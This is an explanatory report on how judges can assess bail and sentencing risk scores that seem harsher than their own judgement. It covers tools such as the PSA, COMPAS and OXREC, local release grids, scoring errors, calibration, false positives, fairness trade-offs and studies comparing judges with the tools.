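# How judges should treat a risk score that looks harsher than their own assessment, in bail and sentencing

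## What is a risk score, and how does it reach the judge?

A criminal risk score is a number or category that places a defendant in a group with a known past rate of missed court dates, new arrests or reoffending. Many American courts give judges these scores when the judges decide whether someone awaiting trial goes home or stays in jail, and when they sentence someone after a conviction. The judge makes the final decision in both settings, which can be awkward when the score points to a harsher outcome than the judge would have chosen without it.

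### Bail and sentencing

Bail comes first, often within a day of the arrest, when nothing has been proved and the law presumes the defendant innocent. The judge can release the person on a promise to come back (release on recognizance), add conditions such as regular check-ins or electronic monitoring, require money (cash bail), or order detention until trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, gives the legal purposes of bail as protecting the community from further crime and getting the defendant back to court, not punishment. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), a national initiative that promotes changes in bail practice, cites the Supreme Court's statement that liberty is the norm and detention before trial "the carefully limited exception".

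Setting cash bail can have the same effect as ordering detention if the defendant cannot pay. McKay describes how police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White in August 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, so he spent the next 83 days in jail waiting for his trial.

A sentencing judge chooses a punishment for an act that the defendant has admitted or that a court has found proved. A forecast of new crime can be a reason for prison instead of probation, or for a longer term, but the judge also weighs the gravity of the act and what the person deserves for it. The chance of reoffending is therefore one consideration among several, whereas a bail judge has little to consider besides the chance of a missed hearing or a new arrest.

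### How the Public Safety Assessment turns a record into a score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a useful example to follow from start to finish because its rules are public and many courts use it. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy, developed it in 2013 from a large set of pretrial records. The foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) gives the size of that set as 1.5 million cases, while the *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* gives it as about 750,000, both from about 300 jurisdictions. Researchers chose the nine facts in the records that best predicted what people did after release: the defendant's age and eight facts about the current charge and past record.

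Court or jail staff look these facts up. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) limits them to official records of adult cases, so they may not use juvenile history or anything the defendant says in an interview. If the state or national criminal-history database is down, they must not complete the assessment. A missed hearing counts only if the court responded, for instance with a warrant, and the person was not in custody at the time. Convictions are counted by charge, so convictions on two violent charges from one incident count as two prior violent convictions.

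The nine facts feed three separate predictions, as APPR's *How the PSA Works* lays out:

| Factor | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | | yes | only if 20 or younger with a current violent charge |
| Current violent charge | | | yes |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | yes | yes | yes |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | yes* | yes | yes* |
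| Prior felony conviction | yes* | yes | yes* |
| Prior violent conviction | | yes | yes |
| Missed court in the past two years | yes | yes | |
| Missed court more than two years ago | yes | | |
| Prior sentence to jail or prison | | yes | |

*For these predictions staff record only whether the person has any prior conviction, of either kind.

Each factor carries points, and the number can differ from one prediction to another. Software adds up the points and converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new arrest, and a flag for violence that is present or absent. A higher score means a higher risk. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff to calculate the scores by hand, because people make mistakes, or to combine the three results into one number.

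The table leaves out the defendant's job, housing and family, as well as the strength of the evidence. The current charge matters only if it is violent.

Before adopting the PSA, Kentucky used a scale of twelve yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points in total, which McKay reproduces in full. It was in use from March 2011 to July 2013. A defendant charged with a new offense while another case was pending got 7 points. A prior misdemeanor conviction, an earlier failure to appear and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2 points each, bringing the total to 13, the top of the "moderate" band. One prior felony conviction added 1 more point and moved the same defendant into "high". Judges saw only the name of the band, so they could not tell a score of 14 from a score of 24.

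Most of the tools that reach judges are short point scales of this kind and don't resemble modern machine-learning systems. Statisticians chose the PSA's weights from past data, and every county applies the same ones. A clerk could add up the score by hand if the rules allowed it. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, a RAND report (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), includes such tools under a deliberately broad definition of artificial intelligence and acknowledges that people still argue over the label.

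### How a local rule turns the score into a recommendation

A recommendation is the action that a local rule attaches to a score, so it isn't itself a statistic. For the PSA, the rule is a grid with the missed-court score along one side, the new-arrest score along the other, and a level of release in each box.

A local committee fills in the boxes. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* suggests including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, jail staff, police and victim services, and it leaves them to decide everything from the level in each box to the colours. They base each level on what they would typically want for a person with those scores, given local law and the staff available for supervision. At first they do not know how often people with a given score succeed in their own county, because nobody there has used the tool yet. APPR offers them the rates from the places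 where researchers developed the PSA and asks them to revise the grid once they have local figures.

Two jurisdictions can treat the same scores very differently. Suppose a defendant scores 4 for missed court and 4 for new arrest. In rural California, the Superior Court of Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* labels those scores "73% Likely to Appear" and "68% Likely Arrest Free" and assigns Level 1, the lowest of three. The defendant gets court date reminders and the conditions that statute requires of everyone. Even the worst scores on the grid lead only to Level 3, which adds phone check-ins, a monthly office visit and any conditions specific to the case. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* puts the same pair of scores at Risk Level 4 of 5, and a violence flag raises the defendant one more level. The levels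 are not exactly equivalent, but the defendant is at the bottom of the county's scale and near the top of the city's. The difference comes from what each place chose to do about the scores, not from a statistical error.

Whether a PSA grid can recommend detention depends on whether it uses the older or the newer design. The first courts to adopt the tool used a Decision Making Framework, which combined scores and charges into a recommended decision. In 2018 Arnold Ventures, which now manages the foundation's work, replaced it with the Release Conditions Matrix, a grid that applies only after the judge has decided to release someone. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* urges courts on the old design to switch, to remove recommendations of detention and cash bail from their grids, and to stop raising the level automatically for serious charges. It adds that scores alone should not justify holding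 anyone before trial. Even for the newer grid, APPR prefers the term "presumptive" conditions to "recommendation", meaning a starting point that the judge adjusts to the case.

Counties have not always followed the guidance. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *Scan of Pretrial Practices* (2019), a survey of 91 jurisdictions, found that two in three counties used a pretrial tool and that half of the counties used it to set money bond, which the institute regards as misuse.

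A legislature can also write the rule. Kentucky's judges had been receiving risk categories for years when, in June 2011, a new state law recommended no cash bail for anyone rated low or moderate. The law attached an action to the prediction without changing the prediction itself. It made no recommendation for defendants rated high, so a judge who jailed one of them was not following a recommendation, even if the word "high" may have suggested one.

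### What the judge sees

In Kentucky, staff enter the arrest into a database, interview the defendant and run the PSA, all within 24 hours of booking (Kentucky Court of Justice, 2026). Some defendants qualify for release under standing orders of the state's supreme court, and the rest go before a judge. Elsewhere, a county can use the *PSA Scoring App*, which calculates the scores, looks up the local grid and prepares the report for the court.

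*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the PSA report used in an experiment in four Utah counties, where judges received it in some cases and not in others. The report, a printout or computer file, listed the scores, the values of the nine factors, the events in the person's record behind those values, and the recommendation under the local framework. The judge read it online next to the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and the results of any criminal records search the judge chose to run. No hearing took place at this stage, and neither the defendant nor a lawyer had said anything. The judge then chose between release on recognizance, low cash bail, high cash bail and detention without bail.

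The report contains both a prediction and a policy, which a judge may find hard to distinguish on a busy day. For a judge who doubts the result, the list of factors and events is the useful part because it shows where the points came from.

An override is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. A lenient override is milder than the recommendation, such as release where the grid calls for cash bail, and a harsh override is more severe. A harsh override would be a natural response to an example in APPR's guide, in which a person with no criminal record faces a first-degree violent charge. That person will score very low, and the grid may suggest few conditions or none. This report is about lenient overrides, though judges are often harsher than the tool, as Imai and colleagues found in Utah.

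### COMPAS and the tools used at sentencing

The best-known tool at sentencing is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. It is a commercial product, and its maker has treated the details of the calculation as a trade secret. Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge in Wisconsin had a COMPAS assessment, argued in court that he could not check how the company had arrived at his score. According to Chohlas-Wood's 2020 report for the Brookings Institution, Loomis also objected to using group tendencies to sentence an individual and to including gender in the model. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016, partly because COMPAS had not been the sole basis of the sentence. Courts have also used COMPAS before trial, and its error rates for Black and white defendants became the subject of a long dispute.

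A judge with a PSA report can trace a high score to, say, a pending charge and two missed hearings. With COMPAS, the judge and the defence can see the inputs and the score, but the developer has not disclosed enough for them to work out how COMPAS calculated it.

### How many courts use them

Warren and colleagues call risk assessment and prediction the most mature and widely deployed class of algorithms in criminal justice, but warn that comprehensive figures on adoption are scarce. The best recent counts are for bail. A survey of bail laws by Petis (2026) of the R Street Institute, a think tank, lists 24 states, including Hawaii, under the use of pretrial risk assessment. APPR's *Implementing the PSA* lists four entire states (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) as having adopted the PSA, along with 148 counties and cities in 24 other states, by a count of its entries. Several of the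 additions are dated 2025 and 2026. The list gives the year each place started but not whether any has stopped, so it probably overstates current use somewhat.

Counts that include every local tool are higher. The Appeal's *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration* reported on a database, now some years old, of tools from 46 states and more than 1,000 counties. The information on sentencing is less precise. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, by the privacy organisation EPIC, reports that almost every state uses risk tools, many of them before trial and others at sentencing, in prisons and in parole decisions. It does not give the number of courts that use them for each purpose.

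### Base rate, calibration and false positives

Arguments about risk scores often use the terms "calibrated", "false positive" and "base rate". On the Calaveras grid, a new-arrest score of 6 is labeled "47% Likely Arrest Free". Suppose judges release 100 people with that score. If police arrest about 53 of them again before trial, the score is calibrated, meaning that the predicted event happens to people with that score about as often as the label indicates. If the county calls a 6 "high risk", the other 47 are false positives, people classed as high risk who would not be arrested again if released. A score can therefore be perfectly calibrated and still produce many false positives. The base rate is how common the event is among all defendants in the group, whatever their scores.

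### Three ways to find a score too harsh

A judge who thinks a report is too harsh could mean three quite different things. These objections are easy to confuse because they all lead to the same lenient override, but evidence that a tool predicts well answers only one of them.

Sometimes the judge thinks the probability is lower. The defendant with two 4s has about a 32% chance of a new arrest, according to the Calaveras labels, but the judge may know that he has moved in with his parents and started a job since his last missed hearing. Facts like these, which the judge has and the tool does not use, are private information. Or the judge may notice from the list of events that his three prior violent convictions all came from one fight, though the scoring manual puts him in the same top category for that factor as people with three attacks years apart. A clerk may also have entered something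 wrongly. These disagreements are about facts, and we can ask whether judges who trust their own estimate in such cases turn out to be right.

A judge can also accept the 32% and still deny that it justifies jail. About two in three such people would have no new arrest, and the PSA's definition of a "new arrest" includes a citation or a summons, so the chance of violence is well below 32%. This judge and a stricter colleague disagree about the detention threshold, the probability of harm above which detention is justified, and more data on the defendant would not resolve that disagreement. Similarly, in sentencing, a judge may believe a forecast of reoffending and still consider prison more than the offence deserves.

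A judge may also accept the score but object to the local rule. A New Orleans judge who thinks two 4s call for little more than a text message before each court date agrees, in effect, with the committee in Calaveras County. The scores are the same in both places, so the disagreement is not about the PSA's accuracy. How much weight the judge should give the rule depends on who wrote it and with what authority. A judge owes less deference to a grid that local officials agreed on as a starting point than to a recommendation enacted by a legislature, but may have good reason to depart from either if it was written for the typical defendant and this one is not typical.

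## What does the score rest on, and what does "high risk" mean?

A judge who finds a score surprisingly high can start by checking the facts behind it, since one wrong entry can sometimes change the category. On Kentucky's old twelve-question scale, a pending case added 7 points and "high" began at 14. Suppose a defendant scored 14, but prosecutors had dropped the pending case a week before the new arrest and nobody had updated the database. The correct score would be 7. The defendant was therefore not high risk under the scale's own rules, and the judge can set the label aside without deciding whether the scale predicts well.

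### Checking the inputs

Other harsh scores follow the rules correctly but rest on less evidence than the risk category suggests. The PSA counts convictions, so a charge that ended in dismissal should add nothing. While a charge is still open, however, it adds points to all three predictions, however strong or weak the case is. The PSA also separates hearings missed in the past two years from earlier ones, but it treats a hearing missed three years ago the same as one missed twenty years ago, so a forty-year-old can still carry points for a hearing missed at nineteen. Older missed hearings presumably did help to predict new ones in the data behind the tool, but that is an average over people who missed one hearing in their youth and people who missed many.

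Scores from tools that rely on an interview are more open to doubt. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, the agencies that prepare risk reports and supervise people on release. Of these, 26 were supervisors and data analysts in 11 states. The other 48, mostly pretrial officers or their supervisors, worked in Virginia, where every pretrial agency uses the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI). Riley also shadowed officers and attended bail hearings in eight jurisdictions.

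One of the VPRAI's questions is whether the defendant has a job. An officer told Riley that 20 hours of work a week was enough, even without tax papers to prove it. A colleague in the same agency told her that the minimum was 30 hours and that odd jobs did not count. A defendant who does 25 hours of odd jobs a week would therefore be employed according to the first officer and unemployed according to the second. Officers also interpret the question about drug abuse differently. The state manual lists drug treatment "in the past" as a possible sign of a history of abuse, but does not specify how far back. One officer relied on convictions, counselling and failed tests, while another relied on what defendants told her in conversation.

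The PSA needs no interview, but someone still has to decide which local offences count as violent. The pretrial manager of a rural county told Riley that counties in her state did this differently. Some received finished scores from the state, while others calculated them from raw data, and the state agency had told all of them to fill in the software's fields however made most sense to them. The same record could therefore produce a violence flag in one county but not in another.

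Sometimes there is no score because the interview never took place, and its absence is weak evidence about the defendant. A public defender told Riley that courts hold a note about non-cooperation against the client, but pretrial officers in one Virginia jurisdiction suspected jail staff of inventing refusals to avoid arranging interviews.

### Who wrote the recommendation?

In Virginia, a rule called the Praxis combines the risk level with the type of charge to recommend release or detention. Pretrial officers may override the recommendation before the judge sees the report if they explain why in a short paragraph. State guidelines limit overrides to 15% of cases. Some officers avoid the limit by leaving the recommendation unchanged and adding a written comment on "aggravating" or "mitigating" circumstances.

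The judge can at least see these changes, but others are hidden. One officer told Riley that when a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, the officer would change the answers on employment and drug use "to see where it falls". Usually this made no difference, but in a few cases the recommendation flipped, and the officer then decided whether the new answer seemed legitimate enough to keep. The judge in such a case receives a recommendation that appears to come straight from the tool.

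Officers gave Riley several reasons for recommending something harsher than the tool did. One thought that a homeless daily heroin user with no family would die if released, which is a risk the tool does not try to predict. Another, worried about how it would look, would not recommend bond for people charged with sexual offences against children, who often have no record and therefore score low. An officer who did the same for rape charges did not want the pretrial agency to be blamed for a later crime, and so chose to override the computer and "let the judge override me".

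That last arrangement is worrying if the judge doesn't know about it. The officer recommends detention expecting the judge to correct it where necessary, while the judge may give the recommendation weight, assuming it reflects the officer's view of the risk. It also changes what counts as leniency. If the officer changed the tool's recommendation from release to detention, a judge who releases the defendant is departing from the officer's recommendation but agreeing with the tool's. So the judge should ask what the tool recommended before anyone changed it.

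Riley's interviews show that these things happen but not how often. She found her first participants through a grant programme for places trying to reduce their jail populations, and in Virginia people from 22 of the 35 agencies agreed to talk. Overrides can also be lenient. Riley points out that where one officer recommends jail for a drug user, another might recommend release with counselling. One officer she interviewed thought nobody should override the tool. Kentucky has removed much of the variation in scoring by having staff in state-run call centres calculate the PSA. But its officers also write reports on defendants' finances, conduct and drug use, and these can make a judge more lenient or harsher.

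### When the software is wrong

A risk score can be wrong even when the answers entered into the tool are correct. The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors and courts on suspects and convicted people, and its staff have had to run OXREC (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool) on each of them. They did so about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined the program code for its February 2026 report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), and concluded that the service had never applied the tool correctly since introducing it in 2018.

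OXREC has one formula for people in detention and another for everyone else. The software had swapped them, so its estimates were too low for people in detention and too high for everyone else. In the formula for general reoffending, the weight for drug problems was 0.512 when it should have been 0.571, which made the estimates for drug users too low. The service had also left out two of the tool's original inputs, migration background and severe mental illness. It dropped migration background to avoid discrimination. Since 30.75% of the prisoners in the original data had a migration background, the Dutch version gave every person 30.75% of the weight attached to it. For severe mental illness, it calculated every score as if the person had none.

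To see how much this mattered, the inspectors calculated the score for every possible combination of answers, about 2.9 million, with and without the errors. For general reoffending, the errors changed the risk category in 21% of combinations, making it too low in 14.4% and too high in 6.7%. For violent reoffending, the category was too low in 4.2% and too high in 1.7%. The simulation gave a very rare combination of answers as much weight as a common one, so these percentages are not shares of real defendants. Where the software overestimated the risk of general reoffending, the average overestimate was 6.2 percentage points, and some were more than 15.

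A Dutch judge who was surprised to see "high" next to the name of someone living at home may therefore have been right, though nobody in the courtroom could have known why. The probation officer's opinion was a weak safeguard. Officers saw the OXREC result immediately before they entered their final judgement, and a training podcast told them that their judgement without the tool was about as reliable as tossing a coin. The officer's judgement matched the tool's result in 78% of cases. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid could not tell how many officers would have reached the same view without the tool, but a judge who reads "high" from both the tool and the officer in one report should not treat them as two independent assessments.

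OXREC's formula and weights were public all along, so outsiders could check whether the formula was sensible. But somebody also had to check that the software followed it, and for seven years nobody did. Claudia van Bruggen (2026), the state secretary responsible for probation, told parliament in March in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* that the probation service had paused OXREC on 12 February. She said it was impossible to establish afterwards whether the errors had changed any officer's advice, let alone a court's decision. A judge or defence lawyer who can see the PSA's nine factors has a better chance of noticing an error in time to correct it.

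### What event, and over what period?

Even if a score is correct, a judge needs to know what outcome "high risk" refers to and over what period. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid gives a fictional example of what a Dutch probation officer would see. The person has a 25% chance of reoffending within one year and a 36% chance within two. The chance of violent reoffending is 5% within one year and 7% within two. A prosecutor seeking a harsh outcome could cite the 36% and a defence lawyer the 5%, and both would be quoting the tool accurately.

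For bail, the period runs until the trial, and its length varies. Someone who waits a year has more time to miss a hearing or get arrested than someone who waits six weeks, but a label such as "68% Likely Arrest Free" averages short and long waits. If the trial is next month, the defendant's risk is probably lower than the label implies.

Tools also differ in what they count as failure. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in the courts, lists new arrests, missed hearings and new convictions among the outcomes developers try to predict. Some arrests never lead to a conviction, so a tool that predicts arrests will normally give the same group a higher number than one that predicts convictions. The PSA can count a citation as a new arrest, so a judge who is mainly worried about violence should look at its violence flag before its new-arrest score.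 The judge then needs to know how often people with that flag are arrested for violence.

### On whom did researchers test the tool?

Researchers usually judge a risk tool by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who went on to reoffend has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool has an AUC of 1.

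Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, which found values from 0.64 to 0.73. At those values, the tools would put roughly a third of such pairs in the wrong order. Another review, of nine tools used at sentencing, found values from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. With smaller studies included, the values ranged from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. These tools are clearly better than nothing at sorting people into riskier and less risky groups, but they are far from able to pick out the individuals who will reoffend.

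The AUC depends only on the order in which the tool ranks people, so it can't show whether the scores are too high. If a developer doubled every probability, the AUC would stay the same, but every defendant would look twice as dangerous. Checking calibration would show whether the predicted outcome occurs for about 32% of the people scored at 32%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few validation studies include a measure of calibration.

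OXREC shows that a tool can overestimate risk when it is used in a new country. Its developers at Oxford derived the weights from 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons at some time between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch service wanted to use it on a much wider population, including suspects whom no court had convicted. Before adopting it, the service asked the developers to test it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. More importantly, the tool greatly overestimated how many of the Dutch group would reoffend, so the developers scaled down everyone's prediction by the same factor. Without that test, Dutch courts would have received scores that were too harsh for the typical defendant.

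The correction fixed the average but left the Swedish weights in place. Eleven of the thirteen inputs were also defined differently in the Netherlands. In the Swedish data, a person counted as employed with at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch service also counted volunteer work and looking after children. The researchers who ran the Dutch test thought such differences might have contributed to the weaker result. By 2025, the service had not retrained or retested the tool.

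American judges can ask the same questions about the percentages on their own grids, such as the 32% chance of a new arrest that goes with a score of 4 in Calaveras County. If that figure comes from the places where researchers developed the PSA, it is only a first guess until somebody counts how many local people with a 4 were arrested again after release.

### What the tool leaves out

The PSA ignores employment, housing and family ties. People with a score of 4 include some with steady jobs and some without, and the 32% is the average for all of them. A judge who learns that the defendant has a steady job therefore has some reason to go below 32%, just as one who learns that the defendant has no job has some reason to go above it. It would be a mistake to assume that everything missing from the score points towards leniency. In the OXREC case, leaving out severe mental illness made the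 scores too low for people who had it.

What a tool includes can be just as contentious. OXREC's inputs include income and a score for the person's neighbourhood. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes both as likely proxies for race or nationality, and Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that the probation service had not met the strict conditions for using them. The service had claimed that the neighbourhood score changed the result by only 0 to 2% on average, and the inspectors pointed out that such a small effect makes it hard to argue that the tool needs it. Age is less controversial as a predictor, but it is awkward at sentencing because being young raises the risk score and is also often a reason to blame someone less.

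### How high is "high"?

Somebody has to decide where "high" begins, and the data cannot settle it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice normative, meaning that it depends on how bad one thinks each kind of mistake is. The Dutch probation service used several tools at once, with quite different cut-offs:

| Tool and event | Low | In between | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| OXREC, any reoffending | under 30% | 30% to 50% | above 50% |
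| OXREC, violent reoffending | under 10% | 10% to 30% | above 30% |
| STATIC-99R, reoffending by men accused or convicted of sexual offences | under 7.8% | 7.8% to 19.6% (two bands) | 19.6% and above |

A 20% chance is "low" on the first of these scales, in the middle on the second, and "high" on the last. This may be reasonable, since a sexual offence is worse than the average offence and even a smaller chance of one might be worth taking seriously. But the reader of the report has to know which scale it uses. Officers who ran the STATIC-99R saw the points for each question and the name of the category, but no percentage, and the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid warned that they could misread the result.

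For rare events such as violence, even a useful tool will mostly flag people who would not have done anything violent. Suppose, in a made-up example, that judges release 1,000 defendants and that police would arrest 50 of them for violence before trial. A tool flags half of those 50 and one in ten of the other 950, which is 95 people.

| | Violent arrest | No violent arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
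| Flagged | 25 | 95 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 855 | 880 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 120 people with a flag, 25 (21%) would be arrested for violence, so 79% of the flags are false positives. If the judges detained everyone with a flag, they would jail almost four people who would not be arrested for violence for every one who would. They would also release half of the people who would be arrested for violence.

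The flag is still informative. People without one have a 2.8% chance of being arrested for violence, and people with one have about seven times that risk. Most flagged people are still not arrested for violence because so few people are in the first place. The tool wrongly flags only one in ten of the people who would not be arrested for violence, but they outnumber those who would be by nineteen to one. A judge would be wrong to assume that a flagged person will probably attack somebody, and also wrong to dismiss the flag as noise because 79% of flagged people are not arrested for violence.

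Overall accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is a poor measure of how useful a risk tool is. The tool in the example is correct for 880 of the 1,000 defendants, or 88%. A tool that never flagged anyone would be correct for 95% of them, but it would be useless because it wouldn't help a judge tell higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

### Broward County and the impossibility of equal errors

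False positives are also at the centre of the best-known dispute about risk scores. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with what the same people did over the following two years. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) describes the response from the company that makes COMPAS, then called Northpointe. The company said its scores had "predictive parity", which means that Black and white defendants with the same label reoffend at about the same rate.

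Both could be true at once, and they more or less had to be. Suppose the 1,000 defendants in the example above are group A, and there is also a group B of 1,000 in which police would arrest 100 for violence instead of 50. The tool again flags half of the people who would be arrested, which is now 50. The developer wants a flag to mean a 21% chance of a violent arrest in both groups. Those 50 people must therefore be 21% of everyone flagged in group B, so the tool must flag 240 people, including 190 who would not be arrested for violence. That is 21% of the 900 people in group B who would not be arrested for violence, compared with 10% in group A. Someone who would not be arrested for violence is therefore about twice as likely to be flagged in group B, even though a flag means the same thing in both groups.

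The developer could instead require the tool to flag 10% of the harmless people in each group. Group B would then have 90 false flags and 50 correct ones. A flagged person would have a 36% chance of a violent arrest in group B but only a 21% chance in group A. A judge who read "flagged" the same way for everyone would overestimate the danger from flagged people in group A compared with those in group B.

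The general result needs only a little algebra. Let *p* be the base rate in a group, *t* the share of people who would have the event whom the tool flags, *f* the share of everyone else whom it flags, and *v* the share of flagged people who have the event. Counting up the flags gives *v* = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*), which we can rearrange as

*f* = *t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

If *t* and *v* are the same in two groups but *p* is different, *f* must also be different, unless the tool makes no false flags or catches nobody. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this argument in 2017, and other researchers proved similar results for scores with many levels. As long as the base rates differ, improving the software cannot produce a realistic score that is calibrated for both groups and has equal error rates.

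ProPublica's finding therefore does not by itself give a judge reason to think that a particular Black defendant's score is too high. If the score is calibrated, it indicates the same risk for that defendant as for anyone else with the same score. The finding is a reason to worry about a policy of detaining people based on the score, because the people jailed unnecessarily will come disproportionately from the group with the higher base rate.

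### Can we trust the arrest records?

The analysis so far treats arrest rates as if they were rates of offending. Suppose that groups A and B behave identically, and that 200 people in each commit a violent offence while awaiting trial. Police patrol group B's neighbourhoods more heavily, so they arrest 100 of the 200 in group B but only 50 in group A. The recorded base rates are then 5% for group A and 10% for group B, as in the example, and a tool perfectly calibrated to arrests will rate group B as twice as dangerous. Heavier policing also leaves people in group B with longer records, which add points to their next score.

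Cofone and Khern-am-nuai use this problem to challenge the common view that making a tool fairer makes it less accurate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had argued in 2017 that satisfying the usual definitions of fairness would reduce public safety somewhat, because courts would have to release some riskier people. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that this loss is measured using arrests. If arrests exaggerate the risk of one group, a fairness constraint that pulls the tool away from arrests may bring it closer to actual offending, so the loss of safety could be small, or safety could even improve. They also reanalysed the Broward data with methods meant to isolate the effect of race, and estimate that Black defendants receive scores 12% to 19% higher than other defendants with the same recorded characteristics.

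The argument about cost is sound as far as it goes, but it is hard to confirm. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that there are no reliable figures on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. Without that data, no one can show whether the base rates really differ. The estimate of 12% to 19% also depends on the dataset containing everything relevant that goes into a COMPAS score, which outsiders cannot fully verify because the company has not disclosed the calculation. The cost of correcting a tool therefore seems smaller than a comparison with arrest data would suggest, but nobody knows by how much.

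Ignoring the score does not protect a judge from a misleading criminal record, because the judge reads the same record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the judge as having everything in the tool's data, plus private information and distractions such as the defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness. If heavy policing has made the record longer than the defendant's behaviour would justify, it will mislead a judge who reads it in the ordinary way about as much as it misleads the tool.

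The judge can consider how each entry came to be recorded. Police usually find drugs by searching people, so a string of possession arrests partly reflects how often they searched this person. They more often learn of an assault from a victim's call. The court records missed hearings, so those entries depend less on patrols. If a harsh score rests mainly on arrests and convictions for minor offenses that police find by looking for them, the judge has a specific reason to think it too high. If it rests on two recent missed hearings and a conviction for assault, the general unreliability of arrest data is a much weaker reason to depart from it.

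## When judge and score disagree, who tends to be right?

A judge may check the record behind a harsh score, find no mistake in it, and still think the defendant is less risky than the score implies. How much the judge should trust that impression depends partly on how often judges in this position have been right. This is difficult to measure because researchers can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

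### The missing outcomes

Court records show what happens after a judge releases someone against a recommendation to detain, but when a judge jails someone against a recommendation to release, nobody finds out whether that person would have come to court and stayed out of trouble. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the "label", the outcome they want to predict, exists only for the people whom judges selected for release.

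Evaluating lenient overrides also requires estimating what jailed defendants would have done if released, even though the outcome of every lenient override can be observed. Suppose a judge releases 100 people against the tool's advice and police rearrest 20 of them. Whether the judge chose well depends on the people with similar scores whom the same judge kept in jail. If police would have rearrested 40 in 100 of those people had they been released, the judge picked out the safer ones to release. If police would have rearrested 20 in 100, the judge did no better than choosing at random.

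Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain why we can't simply assume that jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same score. If a judge jails one defendant because he made a threat at the police station, and releases another with the same score who made no threat, the two are not alike. The assumption works only if the judge's private information doesn't help predict behavior, and we are trying to find out whether it does.

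*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines how many bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did worse than the city's risk tool. The answer depends heavily on how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which can't be observed. The paper considers two extremes, one where all of them would have behaved well and one where all would have missed court or been arrested. Between these extremes, the share of judges who did worse than the tool ranged from 0% to 98%, so the raw data alone barely narrow the answer.

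Their solution relies on differences in leniency between judges, some of whom release about 70% of defendants and others more than 95%. In this city the judge on shift takes the case, so defendants arrested at the same time and place get a strict or a lenient judge more or less by chance. When a judge releases nearly everyone with a low score, we can therefore see how often such people get into trouble, including the ones a stricter judge would have jailed. Where no judge releases everyone, Angelova and colleagues plot each judge's release rate against the rate of trouble among the people that judge released, draw a line through the points, and read off its value at 100% release. This extrapolation is often short, because for the lower scores at least one judge usually releases everybody.

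In their Utah experiment, Imai and colleagues could instead obtain the files the judges had seen, because the judges there decided on paper. If nothing outside the file influenced the decision, a released defendant can stand in for a jailed one with an equivalent file. That assumption is plausible when a judge only reads documents, but it would be much harder to defend if the judge had also watched the defendant and listened to a lawyer.

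### Which of them is harsher?

The mid-Atlantic city's tool has scores like the PSA's. It recommends detention for anyone with the top score of 6 for new arrest, which is about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of these recommendations, so the defendant went home before trial. They overrode 12% of the tool's recommendations for release.

The judges were roughly as lenient as the tool overall. They released 83% of defendants, and the tool recommended release for about 84%. The judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and only 12% of the recommendations to release, but recommendations to release were so much more common that the two kinds of override affected similar numbers of people. In about 9% of all cases the judges released someone the tool would have detained, and in about 10% they detained someone it would have released.

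In Utah, judges were clearly harsher than the PSA. In 52.7% of all cases decided without the PSA report, they set cash bail when the PSA recommended release on recognizance. In only 5%, they released someone without bail when the PSA recommended something stricter. When judges had the report, the figures were 46.1% and 5.6%.

The two sets of figures measure slightly different things. The Utah figures count any cash bail as harsh, even if the defendant paid it within the hour, while the mid-Atlantic figures depend on whether the defendant actually got out of jail. Still, it is common for a judge to find the score too harsh in the mid-Atlantic data and unusual in Utah. A Utah judge who is usually stricter than the PSA but wants to be more lenient in a particular case may well have noticed something specific about it. That is only a guess about motives, and the judge could still be wrong.

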